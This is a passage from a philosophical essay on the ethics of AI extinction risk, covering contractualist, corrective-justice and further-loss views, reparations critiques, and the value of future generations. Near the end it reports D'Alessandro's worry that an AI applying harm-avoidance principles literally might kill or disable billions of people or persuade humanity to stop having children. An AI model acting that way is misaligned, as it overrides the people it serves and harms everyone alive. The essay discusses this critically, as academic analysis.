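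If everyone shares in the benefits, the average person gains half a year and humanity gains about four billion years of life in total, so expected value favours the launch. But nobody can tell the 20-year-old, or anyone else with more than 45 years left, that the launch was in their interest, so the doctors' answer to the families isn't available here.

People with secure lives have a stronger complaint than others of their age. A 20-year-old who will stay healthy until 100 loses 3.5 years instead of 1.5. Everyone the developer leaves out loses, whatever their age, and the youngest lose most.

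The young would no longer have this objection if success gave everybody more than about nine extra years, because even newborns would then gain in expectation. Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years is far above that. With benefits that large, the launch would be like the chancy vaccine. By Frick's reasoning, the developer could justify to each person a 10% chance of killing everyone, by appealing to that person's own prospects.

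Several people might still object, including someone who hates gambling with her life. Scharding (2021) argues in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that some people could reasonably reject the level of risk that an ex ante contractualist allows, because attitudes to risk differ. A contractualist can reply that a person who won't accept the dangers of traffic, whatever the benefits, is being unreasonable. It would be much harder to call someone unreasonable for refusing a 10% chance of death, even for a very large benefit.

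Jeb, the Amish farmer, is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best answer to his complaint about the flight path is to consider a broader principle. Jeb gets nothing from air travel, but he benefits from a society that lets people live by their own values, and such a society has to tolerate some small risks. I don't think this answer extends to AI.

 10% is not a small risk, and Jeb can't live by his values if the system kills him.

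Anyone might object to being unable to avoid the risk. Scanlon discusses a city that has to dig up hazardous waste, which will release chemicals that damage the lungs of anyone nearby. The officials may go ahead if they warn people to stay indoors, because people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. But no such precaution would protect people from extinction. Contractualists also think it would be wrong to remove the waste in secret, even if fewer people got hurt that way. People would have a similar complaint against an AI developer that hid its own estimates of extinction risk.

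### Eight thousand deaths or a one-in-a-million chance of extinction

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected number of deaths as a product that is certain to kill 8,000 of them at random. Each person's risk is also the same, so Frick would find the complaints equally strong. But the extinction risk has a 99.9999% chance of killing nobody, while the product has no such chance. Independent risks are much closer to the product. If each person separately faced a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that everyone survived would be about 1 in 10³⁴⁷⁴.

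An ex post contractualist who wants to avoid gridlock has to discount complaints that may never arise. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a new flight path with a tiny chance of a crash that kills an islander. At full strength, the islander's complaint would rule out the flights, so Curran discounts it by how unlikely the crash is. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, one reader asked why a disaster that never happens should give anyone an ex post complaint. The reply was that a theory that could be applied only after the outcome was known couldn't help anybody decide.

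After discounting, whoever turns out to die from the product still has a complaint against certain death, but even the worst-off person under the extinction risk has a complaint only against a one-in-a-million chance of death. Steuwer gives the example of a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. Because they would all live or all die, each named Californian faces the same chance of death as "the worst-off Californian". Their complaints are equally weak, so most of the dispute between the ex ante and ex post views disappears.

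This becomes very hard to accept at higher risks. The strongest discounted complaint against a 10% chance of extinction is a tenth as strong as the complaint against a product that is certain to kill one random person. Someone who compares only the strongest complaints would have to object more to the product than to the extinction risk.

An obvious remedy is to treat risks alike whenever the expected number of deaths is the same, but Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist can do this only by adding many weak complaints together. If weak complaints can be added together against Bob's complaint about his leg, it is hard to explain why the football viewers' complaints can't be added together against Jones's.

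Zameska (2025) rejects the remedy. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* gives standpoints known to belong to an actual person priority over standpoints that may belong to no one. The product's victims therefore get priority, because the product will certainly have victims and the extinction risk may have none. Curran likewise points out that an expected number of deaths needn't be a number anyone should expect. The extinction risk has 8,000 expected deaths, but 8,000 people don't die in any of its outcomes. This is a fair reason to treat the one-in-a-million risk more leniently, but it seems a poor reason to treat a 10% risk that way.

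Partial aggregation does better here. Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a dangerous road. Harry has to cross, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him, and Curran infers that a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a nearly certain one. If the chance were 10%, Harry could probably refuse. By the same test, eight billion people's 10% risks are relevant to one person's certain death and together outweigh it. A partial aggregationist can therefore object more to a 10% chance of extinction than to the product with one victim, but less to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction than to 8,000 certain deaths.

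People who are averse to catastrophes rank that last pair the other way round. Steuwer denies that other people's deaths can strengthen a victim's complaint, since a death is just as tragic for the person who dies however many others die. This may be too quick, because a complaint needn't concern only one's own well-being. A mother may mind dying far more if her children will die with her. Her complaint is still one person's, so counting it doesn't require adding up different people's complaints. But it would have to be a million times stronger to make up for the discount.

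People who would never be born can't straightforwardly strengthen the contractualist case against imposing extinction risk either, because after extinction no future person exists to reject anything. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns has written about this problem.

### Launching now or waiting

Scanlon's test compares principles, so the verdict on the developer also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the only choice is between launching now, with five extra years for everyone, and never launching. The newborn has the strongest complaint against launching, at 3.5 years, and the dying patient has the strongest complaint against a ban, at 4.4 years, so the test permits the launch even though the young lose from it. A contractualist could avoid this result by giving more weight to complaints about being put in danger than to those about not getting help.

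The result also depends on the details of the case. A newborn who will live to 100 loses 5.5 years, which is more than the patient stands to gain. Nobody can tell which newborns will live that long, so Frick would give every newborn the average complaint. If something such as their genes already settles that they will, Steuwer would count the full 5.5 years and forbid the launch. If the developer excludes some newborns from the benefits, even an average newborn in that group loses 8 years, and both Frick and Steuwer would forbid the launch.

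Now suppose the developer could cut the risk to 1% by waiting five years. The newborn can expect 76.5 years of life if the developer launches now and 84.2 if it waits, so her complaint against launching now is 7.7 years. The patient will die during the wait, but loses only 4.4 years by it. The newborn's complaint is larger, so the developer has to wait.

People's approval of a risk can also lapse. Frances Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But she thinks the town may not forbid drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if five patients would die as a result. Accepting the risk was once in the pedestrian's interest, but it no longer is. James Lenman, whom Fried quotes, concludes that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at all times. A developer who could justify a project when the risk looked like 1%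 would therefore have to justify it again if testing raised the estimate to 10%.

Contractualists can condemn a 10% extinction risk when the developer shuts people out of the benefits, or when a tolerable delay would make the system much safer. Condemning the risk is harder if the benefits are enormous. If success gave everyone 1,400 extra years, the dying patient would lose about 1,260 expected years if the developer waited, while the newborn would lose about 133 if it launched now. Because the test compares individual complaints without adding them up, the developer could then be required to launch at once for the sake of a single dying patient, at a 10% risk to everyone else. A contractualist can resist this conclusion by denying that a complaint's strength is proportional to the years lost, because a thousandth extra year may matter far less to the patient than growing up matters to the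 newborn.

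## Corrective justice and unpaid debts

Corrective justice applies only once somebody has wronged somebody else, whereas a contractualist can object to a risky launch before anyone has done anything wrong. *Corrective Duties/Corrective Justice*, a survey of the debate, gives the example of someone who carelessly moves their hands and breaks a friend's precious porcelain dog. That person ought to make up for it, perhaps by buying a new one, helping with the repair or apologising.

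The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, whom the survey quotes, holds that corrective justice "links the doer and sufferer of an injustice". On this view the duty holds only between those two people, so whoever broke the dog can't fulfil it by giving a nicer one to a stranger who would enjoy it more.

Philosophers disagree about what the wrongdoer has to put right. Arthur Ripstein, who follows Kant, thinks a right survives being violated, so the wrongdoer must, as far as possible, put the victim where they would have been without the wrong. On the continuity view, correcting a wrong means trying to do late what one should have done earlier. *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* defends a third account, on which wrongdoers have to make up for their failure to show enough concern for the victim's moral status.

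The choice between these accounts affects whether a developer who gambles with extinction ever owes a debt that anyone can collect. Ripstein thinks that someone who behaves badly but leaves other people's bodies and belongings intact has not violated their rights. If he is right, the developer has nothing to correct if the gamble succeeds, and nobody is left to repay if it fails. On the neglect account, a developer who endangers people without regard for them owes them something immediately, and the obvious way to make it up to them is to stop.

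All three accounts, though, require that the developer first broke a duty. Corrective justice can't show by itself that endangering people is wrong, so it depends on a theory of rights against risk for that claim.

### Debts that nobody can collect

Most debts remain after the people who incurred them die. A dead victim's heirs may claim compensation, and a dead wrongdoer's estate may pay it. When a company goes bankrupt, an insurer or a government sometimes pays instead. Even a claim that every court has rejected can succeed decades later, after the law changes.

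Extinction would remove the claimants, the debtors and the institutions together. Every outstanding debt would stay unpaid forever, including debts that nobody has yet acknowledged. This is the strongest argument for the premise that extinction ends all repair, because almost any other disaster leaves somebody who could still put things right.

Nobody could receive compensation for the extinction itself, either. Nozick asked why a society shouldn't let people violate one another's rights whenever they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that nobody can compensate for some injuries, so a rule requiring compensation in effect forbids inflicting them. He also argued that if people may break each other's arms as long as they pay compensation, everyone will be afraid, but only those whose arms are broken will receive any money.

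Relying on payment afterwards also gives companies the wrong incentives. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $500 billion, and its maker could pay that much. The maker's expected liability is $5 billion, which gives it a good financial reason to take precautions. If the accident would instead kill everyone, the expected liability is zero, because nobody would be left to sue. The executives would still want to protect their own lives, but liability would give them no further reason to be careful.

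A developer can't justify extinction risk by promising to pay compensation later, and needs some other justification, such as consent or a fair exchange. But the impossibility of compensating the victims isn't enough to forbid the risk. Nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian either, although the pedestrian's family can receive money, so by that standard driving would be forbidden too.

The developer might try to compensate people in advance for bearing the risk. Suppose each person would accept $10 to bear a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying all eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which a very rich company might manage. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $100,000 a person, or $800 trillion in total, several times the world's annual economic output. People would probably ask for a higher rate as the risk grew, and some would refuse any amount.

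Nozick also thought that those who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the people they stop. If a society forbids an epileptic to drive, it should make up for the disadvantage, because driving is a common and important part of people's lives. He meant this principle to exclude someone who wants to play Russian roulette on others or use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. An AI laboratory looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic, so a government that closed it probably wouldn't owe its investors anything under this principle.

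### What the living owe the dead

People who are already dead may also have a claim against extinction. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), imagine that everyone alive agrees to let humanity die out. On some moral views this would be permissible because it would wrong nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that it would wrong earlier people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

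Their main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger who is ill through no fault of his own, and the operation shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even though he never promised to stay sober.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2021) criticised the argument, partly on the grounds that betraying someone's trust requires an earlier agreement, and nobody living has made one with their ancestors. If I give my neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund, they don't betray me by spending it on a new kitchen.

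Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray the giver's trust, but with adequate justification. The giver trusted them to respond to moral reasons, which isn't the same as obeying the giver's wishes. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept limits on what the dead can demand. For example, nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than they made themselves. A sacrifice can also be more or less worthwhile, so the living needn't get every possible benefit from it.

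Those limits hardly help an AI developer. Making every past sacrifice as worthwhile as possible would require the living to give up a great deal. Not risking everyone's survival requires much less, at least of people who expect to live long lives without AI. The developer also lacks the unanimous agreement in the original case. Living people can already object on their own behalf, so the complaints of the dead strengthen the case against the developer but aren't essential to it.

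The argument fits reparations less well. It concerns people who chose to make sacrifices, whereas enslaved people had their labour and freedom taken from them. Their claim is that somebody robbed them, and keeping humanity alive doesn't return anything. People who died fighting slavery did choose their sacrifice, but a world that survives and never repairs the damage wastes much of it too. So if Kaczmarek and Beard are right, the living have a reason to pay old debts as well as a reason to survive. (A different argument, that extinction would leave humanity's own projects unfinished, doesn't depend on wronging anyone.)

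### "Survival first"

Preventing extinction keeps debtors and claimants alive, but it does not settle any debt between them. Similarly, a debtor who spends the money he owes on medicine may live long enough to repay it, but buying the medicine does not repay any of the debt.

It can also become a reason never to pay. A government might promise to compensate the victims of an old injustice once the yearly risk of extinction from AI has fallen to Russell's one in 100 million. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year, the victims will wait about 20 years. Most of those who are 75 now will be dead by then. If progress stalls or a new danger appears, everyone else will wait longer.

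Extinction risk is a reason to pay debts sooner. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade, a claimant who has to wait ten years has at least a 10% chance of getting nothing. Lenders usually demand quicker repayment when they doubt that the borrower will be around.

A further problem is that every project depends on humanity's survival, including unjust ones. A swindler's plans require it as much as his victims' lawsuit does. A defender can reply that the victims still have a reason to want humanity to survive, just as doctors have a good reason to keep the power on even though torture chambers also need electricity. That is true, but doctors have the same kind of reason to care about the power grid as bakers and teachers do, so maintaining it isn't part of medicine. Likewise, the victims have the same kind of reason to want humanity to survive as anyone with a project does,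 so preventing extinction isn't itself part of corrective justice, and the debts still have to be paid.

The premise is stronger as an objection to imposing the risk, because a government can pay its creditors without risking their lives.

### Structures left unexamined

Some critics think that attention to extinction gets in the way of repairing injustice. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, attacks the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a moral priority, or the top one. She argues that its supporters judge outcomes from an abstract standpoint, adding up well-being across populations, and that this keeps them from seeing injustice. Anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against "structural obstacles to flourishing and the absence of reparations". Crary thinks that understanding those wrongs requires knowing their history and how present institutions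 reproduce them.

Climate change is Crary's main example. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to kill everyone. But its harms already fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups, who are so vulnerable in large part because of past injustice. Crary suspects that Ord and those who share his view rank rogue AI higher because it looks like a hazard they can address with their existing tools. She also objects that the movement treats the economic system that made its donors rich as off limits to criticism.

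Much of this doesn't apply to the reparative premise, which doesn't depend on summing over trillions of future people. Someone who starts from unpaid debts has to ask who owes what to whom, so they can hardly ignore history. Campaigning against extinction also needn't protect existing economic power. For example, the international halt that Scher and colleagues propose would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing work their investors are funding.

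Still, Crary's criticism applies to anyone who cites reparations as a reason to prevent extinction but never mentions a particular debt. Such a person uses the claimants' cause to support an argument without doing anything for the claimants.

### Worlds that have already ended

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to the idea that catastrophe lies wholly in the future. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, he says that Indigenous peoples have already suffered, under colonialism, many of the hardships other people dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. He quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that Native Americans "have seen the end of their respective worlds".

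Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people expect to end. They argue that the popular literature on human extinction is motivated by "securing white futures" rather than by a general concern for the future. Nathan Sears, a specialist in existential risk, took the charge seriously. He looked at his own bibliographies and found "mostly white Anglo men like myself", according to the tribute *Nathan Sears*.

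Human extinction would differ from these earlier catastrophes because it would leave nobody to seek repair. Gross also writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse", and survivors can demand land back, revive a language and take a government to court. Preventing extinction therefore protects Indigenous claimants as well as everybody else, whatever motivates the people who write about it. *Apocalypse from Below* notes that several political theorists who sympathise with the oppressed have defended talk of the end of the world over the past decade.

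Whyte's more damaging argument, in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), concerns what people do in the name of a crisis. Whyte identifies two assumptions that recur in the history of colonialism. One is that the crisis is unprecedented, so the past offers few lessons. The other is that it is urgent, so harm to some people is unfortunate but acceptable.

In the 1950s, for instance, a dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. Its supporters appealed to Cold War needs, and a US senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation". In Uganda, a tree plantation meant to offset Dutch carbon emissions went ahead in a national park whose residents the authorities had violently evicted. Whyte also quotes an Extinction Rebellion activist who said in 2020 that "we don't have time to argue about social justice".

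Both assumptions are common in debates about AI, though some proposals rely on them more than others. A halt to dangerous development would mainly burden the companies that have to stop, although patients hoping for a cure would also lose. People who argue that a careful company must race to build superintelligence before a careless one does come much closer to Whyte's pattern, since they ask everyone to accept a danger now on the grounds that there is no time for anything else.

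Whyte doesn't deny that crises can be real. His alternative relies on what he calls kinship, the moral bonds that let people respond to change together. If he is right, repair may be part of preparing for a catastrophe. A government that has broken its promises to a people for two centuries will struggle to get their cooperation in an emergency.

### Repair as building a just world

In *Reconsidering Reparations*, the Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò defends a "constructive view", on which reparations for slavery and colonialism are a project of building a just world. He thinks that punishing the guilty and mending relationships both matter, but that one-off payments and apologies can be undone if the surrounding system stays the same. Because that system distributes risk in patterns set by empire, he expects unchecked climate change to overwhelm the gains of racial justice movements.

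This gives the reparative premise a better foundation. Extinction would prevent people from building a just world, and on Táíwò's view a threat to the future is a threat to reparations themselves. But his argument about climate doesn't fully apply to AI. He treats climate change as part of the same injustice because it harms formerly colonised countries most. Extinction would kill everyone, although lesser harms from AI might fall most heavily on those countries.

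The constructive view also requires much more than survival. If AI left everyone alive but gave a few companies permanent control of the world's wealth, it would defeat Táíwò's project almost as thoroughly as extinction would. Someone who shares his aims therefore has reason to oppose a safety plan that works by concentrating power in a few trusted laboratories.

Táíwò also does not neglect present claims for the sake of the future. He says direct transfers of money "must retain their central importance". He has also argued that progress is easiest when the interests of elites and the oppressed align, according to the review of *Reconsidering Reparations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Both groups want to avoid extinction, so this shared interest is a promising basis for an alliance, but elites would have no further reason to pay once the danger had passed.

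Táíwò prefers to speak of liability, which doesn't depend on fault. He cites an American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, in which a shipowner who kept a boat tied to a dock during a storm had to pay for the damage to the dock, despite having done nothing blameworthy. The reviewer points out that the shipowner at least caused the damage, whereas Táíwò wants to hold people liable for benefits they inherited. The reviewer suggests that Táíwò needs a principle about what beneficiaries owe. Under such a principle, even an AI start-up founded last year might owe something if its capital came from fortunes that slavery or colonialism built.

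### A firm that would rather fund safety research

Suppose an AI company's fraud-detection system wrongly flags 2,000 people, who lose their welfare payments and in some cases their homes. The company owes each of them $50,000, or $100 million in all. It asks to spend the money on safety research instead, and estimates that this would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

If the estimate is right, the research prevents an expected 80,000 deaths among people now alive. Anyone who ranks the options by expected value will probably tell the company to go ahead.

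The bargain is much worse for the claimants. At the earlier rate of $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, the research is worth about $100 to each of them, but the company would keep $50,000 of that person's money to pay for it. For a typical claimant to break even, the research would have to cut the risk by half a percentage point, 500 times as much as the company expects.

Even then the company would need each person's permission to spend their share on research, because the debt is owed to them. If 1,200 people agree to give up their claims, it may spend $60 million on research but must pay the other 800 people $40 million. A majority vote among the claimants wouldn't change this, just as a majority of someone's creditors can't forgive what he owes the rest.

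All three accounts of correction support the claimants. The research doesn't put them where they would have been without the false accusations, and it isn't what the company should have done for them in the first place. If the original wrong was a lack of concern for them, spending their money without asking them repeats it. Research that stopped the system from repeating the mistake would be more relevant, but it would mostly protect other people.

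The company might answer that it also has a duty to reduce the risk of extinction, and it certainly does if it is helping to create that risk. But it can't meet this duty with money it owes the claimants. It could instead use its profits, raise more money from investors, or delay its next model. A delay would take nothing from the claimants and might reduce the danger more than the research would.

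The hardest version is a real emergency, in which catastrophe is close, only this $100 million can prevent it and there is no time to ask. The company should spend the money. It would be like the shipowner in the storm, who was right to use someone else's dock but still had to pay for it. Once the emergency was over, the company would owe 2,000 people $50,000 each, plus whatever the delay had cost them.

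## Whether the loss of future generations counts

The 2,000 people whom the fraud-detection system wrongly flagged all exist, and each can say how the company harmed them. Extinction would also prevent anyone from being born afterwards, and it is much less clear whom that would harm. Mogensen points out that the deaths alone don't explain why many people find extinction uniquely terrible, since billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, other people will outlive those who die.

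### Going extinct and being extinct

Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Someone can dread the process without seeing anything bad in a world with no people, just as someone can fear a painful death without minding no longer existing.

The default view, which Torres now calls the consensus view, is that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or die early against their will. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves. Further-loss views also count what is missing once no one exists. Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than one in which humanity continues, though most of them accept the consensus view and oppose killing anybody.

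If a superintelligent system killed everyone over the course of a week, an equivalence theorist would have many harms to condemn. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, argues that the last people might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that nobody would outlive them. If the system killed everyone at once, painlessly and without warning, the theorist's verdict would depend on whether death harms the person who dies. Followers of Epicurus deny that it does, but anyone who disagrees would still count eight billion grave harms.

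### Parfit's comparison

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war.

That can't be right if only deaths count. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million, so the first step is 99 times as bad as the second. But if extinction also prevents the 100 trillion future lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate, and preventing each one is as bad as a death, the second step is more than 12,000 times as bad as the first.

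The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. Eighty million people, slightly fewer than live in Germany, might rebuild within a few centuries or die out within one. The more likely they are to die out, the less the two wars differ in how bad they are, even on a further-loss view.

*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) quotes a passage in which Parfit considers not only the number of happy lives but also what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The greatest achievements of these kinds would probably come from later generations. So a person could agree with Parfit about the last 1% while doubting that extra happy people make the world better.

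### Nobody there to object

Contractualists have trouble with both kinds of loss. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would involve psychological traumas.

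She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for reasons of their own, so the value of civilisation in itself doesn't count. A living composer who can't bear the thought that nobody will ever hear her music has a complaint, but it is about her own distress.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) sets out, in order to dispute it, Finneron-Burns's argument that we do not wrong people by never creating them. Finneron-Burns holds that to wrong people is to fail to take their interests into account. On this view, never creating someone places no burden on that person, because there is no such person. It also neglects no interest in existing, since people have to exist before they can have interests.

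It follows that extinction wouldn't be wrong if it involved no involuntary harm to the living. If everyone freely decided not to have children, no one could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Killing eight billion people would be no less wrong, because all of them could object.

Rather oddly, if a catastrophe killed 99% of people, a contractualist would have to consider the hard childhoods of the survivors' grandchildren, because those grandchildren will exist, but if everyone died there would be no grandchildren to consider. Extinction still isn't the lesser wrong, because the additional 80 million people it would kill have a much stronger complaint than anyone with a hard childhood. But a contractualist who condemns extinction more severely does so on behalf of those 80 million people, not anybody's descendants.

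### Can a possible person have a claim?

Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists have given up too quickly on accounting for the unborn. They avoid treating never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, which would make nearly every action wrong. On that account, everyone who might have had a good life suffers a real loss by not being born. Since almost anything we do affects who will be born, for every principle somebody would have a strong reason to reject it.

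Beard and Kaczmarek's own reply uses an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. Suppose a couple could have a daughter, Nora, who would live happily. If they don't have her, they haven't made anything worse for Nora, but they have passed up an outcome that would have been good for her. Beard and Kaczmarek think this is enough to give her a claim.

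They support this with the case of a child whose life would be worse than nothing. Most people think the child's interests count against creating it, so a person's interests can apparently bear on whether that person should exist. Finneron-Burns could answer that the miserable child would exist and could complain, while Nora never will. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this assumes only burdens, not missed benefits, can ground a complaint. The two sides disagree about what a complaint is, and neither has an argument that should persuade the other. Beard and Kaczmarek more or less concede this. They accept that a contractualist may legitimately exclude possible people, but deny that contractualism requires it.

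Even if they are right, a contractualist doesn't get Parfit's enormous gap. They allow claims like Nora's to weigh less than the claims of people who exist. The discount would have to be steep, because otherwise a couple who preferred not to have children would wrong a child by denying it eighty good years. If such a claim counts for a tenth as much, Nora's eighty years count as eight, while the average victim of a catastrophe loses forty. For a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time, adding a hundred trillion more people like Nora makes no difference, because the strongest complaint among them is still worth eight years. The total becomes astronomical only if the complaints can be added together, which a partial aggregationist might allow if they thought a loss of eight years was relevant to a loss of forty.

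### Valuing humanity without counting heads

Frick, who defended the chancy vaccine, takes a different approach in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). The reason he favours for ensuring that humanity survives is that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. He contrasts this with the reason that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal.

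On Frick's view, we can have a strong reason to keep humanity going without having any reason to fill the galaxy with people. Similarly, someone who loves a cathedral wants it to stay standing but needn't want as many cathedrals as possible.

He defends the intuition of neutrality, on which adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Beard and Kaczmarek report that he bases his case partly on road safety. A crash barrier that saves a driver's life also allows all of that driver's later descendants to exist, and their combined well-being may be far greater than the driver's own. Yet nobody includes the descendants when deciding whether the barrier is worth its cost.

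Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that planners leave the descendants out because they know nothing about them. When a policy is meant to help future people, as with research into inherited disease, planners do count them. But that research is mainly about how well future people will live, and someone can care about that without caring how many there will be. The example is therefore weak evidence against neutrality.

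Frick can agree with Parfit that the deaths of the last 1% of people matter in a special way, because 80 million survivors would keep humanity going. But he reaches this view by leaving the usual contractualist framework, since humanity isn't a person and can't reject principles. A developer who ended humanity would destroy something of great value, which is a separate objection from the wrong done to the eight billion victims.

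Knutzen develops another further-loss view from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involves long-term endeavours that aren't complete. Knutzen looks for projects with a goal towards which people can make progress. Science is one, since it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, but art probably isn't, since there is no point at which it would be finished. Such a project is like a relay race so long that the early runners die well before the finish, yet share in the victory if their team wins.

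This is separate from well-being. Knutzen thinks discovering a unified theory of physics would be meaningful even if it made nobody happier. But the argument doesn't support opposing extinction for the sake of reparations. Knutzen holds that justice gives us reasons to make institutions fair and right past wrongs if humanity continues, but that these aren't reasons for it to continue. That is a stronger claim than the objection that survival doesn't provide any reparations. A defender of Táíwò's constructive view could reply that building a just world is also a project people have started, and it is hard to see why completing physics would be a reason for humanity to continue if completing that project isn't.

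### Who counts as humanity

Further-loss theorists also have to say what must survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the word means. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On definitions this broad, a superintelligence that killed every living person might count as humanity's continuation, so the further loss might never occur.

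Mogensen imagines a future with billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains, with psychologies much like ours. Many people wouldn't call that extinction. But he expects those who want to conserve what already exists to define survival more narrowly, as the continuation of beings who resemble us in both body and mind.

An equivalence theorist can ignore the whole question. Eight billion people are dead in either case, whatever their killer goes on to achieve.

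### Views on which an empty world is better

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues that bringing someone into existence is always a harm to that person. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar argues that existing is partly good and partly bad, while never existing has nothing bad about it. He concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people" (quoted in Mogensen).

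The weak point is the bottom right cell, where Benatar treats the absence of pleasure as merely not bad because nobody misses it, even though he treats the absence of pain as good when nobody enjoys it. If both absences were neutral, a happy enough life would be worth starting. The asymmetry also implies that it would be better not to start a life with a century of joy and a single pinprick, which most people will take as a reason to reject the asymmetry.

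Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction by dying out and accepts only the second, so his conclusion doesn't support a reckless AI developer. Other arguments for a world without humans concern animals. Mogensen cites the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who wrote in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet our end with a hearty "Good riddance!"

Toby Handfield reaches a less bleak conclusion. He thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of the people alive near the end. Impartial reasons may support survival for a while, but he expects they will eventually favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants may then have to choose between impartial reasons and their own attachments.

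### When avoiding harm favours extinction

The view that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit is far more widely held than Benatar's. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) shows how easily this view leads to a case against having children. Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and it includes rights views and contractualism. Parents who create a child cause all the pain in the child's life as well as all the pleasure. If harms count for much more than benefits, creating a life is permissible only if that life would be extremely good.

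Suppose a harm weighs five times as much as an equal benefit, and a typical life contains three units of good for every unit of bad. The rule then forbids creating that life, even though most people would be glad to have it. If harms weigh only twice as much, the rule permits creating it. D'Alessandro considers weakening the rule in this way, but worries that the theory becomes more like a simple ranking by results as the two weights get closer.

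Some philosophers make a related argument that nobody may impose serious harm on another person without consent, and a child can't consent to being born. Russell's complaint about AI companies relies on a similar principle. A rights theorist can distinguish the two cases, because living people have lives to lose and a company could ask them, whereas parents have no one to ask. But then the argument against the companies can't rest on lack of consent alone.

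D'Alessandro mainly worries about an AI that takes such principles literally. It might expect people to use it to create perhaps 10²³ or more new minds. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might decide to kill or disable ten billion people first. If it refused to commit any serious wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade us to stop having children. He doesn't claim that deontologists want this. A person who found that their favourite theory supported extinction would probably start to doubt the theory, but he thinks we can't count on an AI to do the same.

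D'Alessandro is less convincing about views on which numbers don't matter at all. The philosopher John Taurek denied that there is more reason to prevent many deaths than to prevent one. Some of his followers would use a weighted lottery to decide whom to save. D'Alessandro objects that in a choice between extinction and losing half the population, this gives only two-to-one odds against extinction. But everyone who dies in the smaller catastrophe also dies in the larger one, so nobody would gain from extinction and there is no conflict between people for a lottery to settle.

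### Three outcomes

Three possible futures show the differences most clearly. In the first, AI kills everyone. In the second, it kills 99% of people and the survivors recover. In the third, an AI encourages people to stop having children, they agree, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. The expected value row assumes 100 trillion future people with good lives, and the prioritarian row counts only people now alive.

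| View | Everyone killed | 99% killed, then recovery | Voluntary end to childbearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Worst outcome | Terrible, but by far the least bad | Nearly as bad as killing everyone |
| Rights | Violates everyone's right to life | Violates nearly everyone's | Permissible if the choice is free |
| Prioritarianism | Worst outcome | Slightly less bad | Bad only if the last people suffer |
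| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Wrong | Wrong for the same reasons | Not wrong without involuntary harm |
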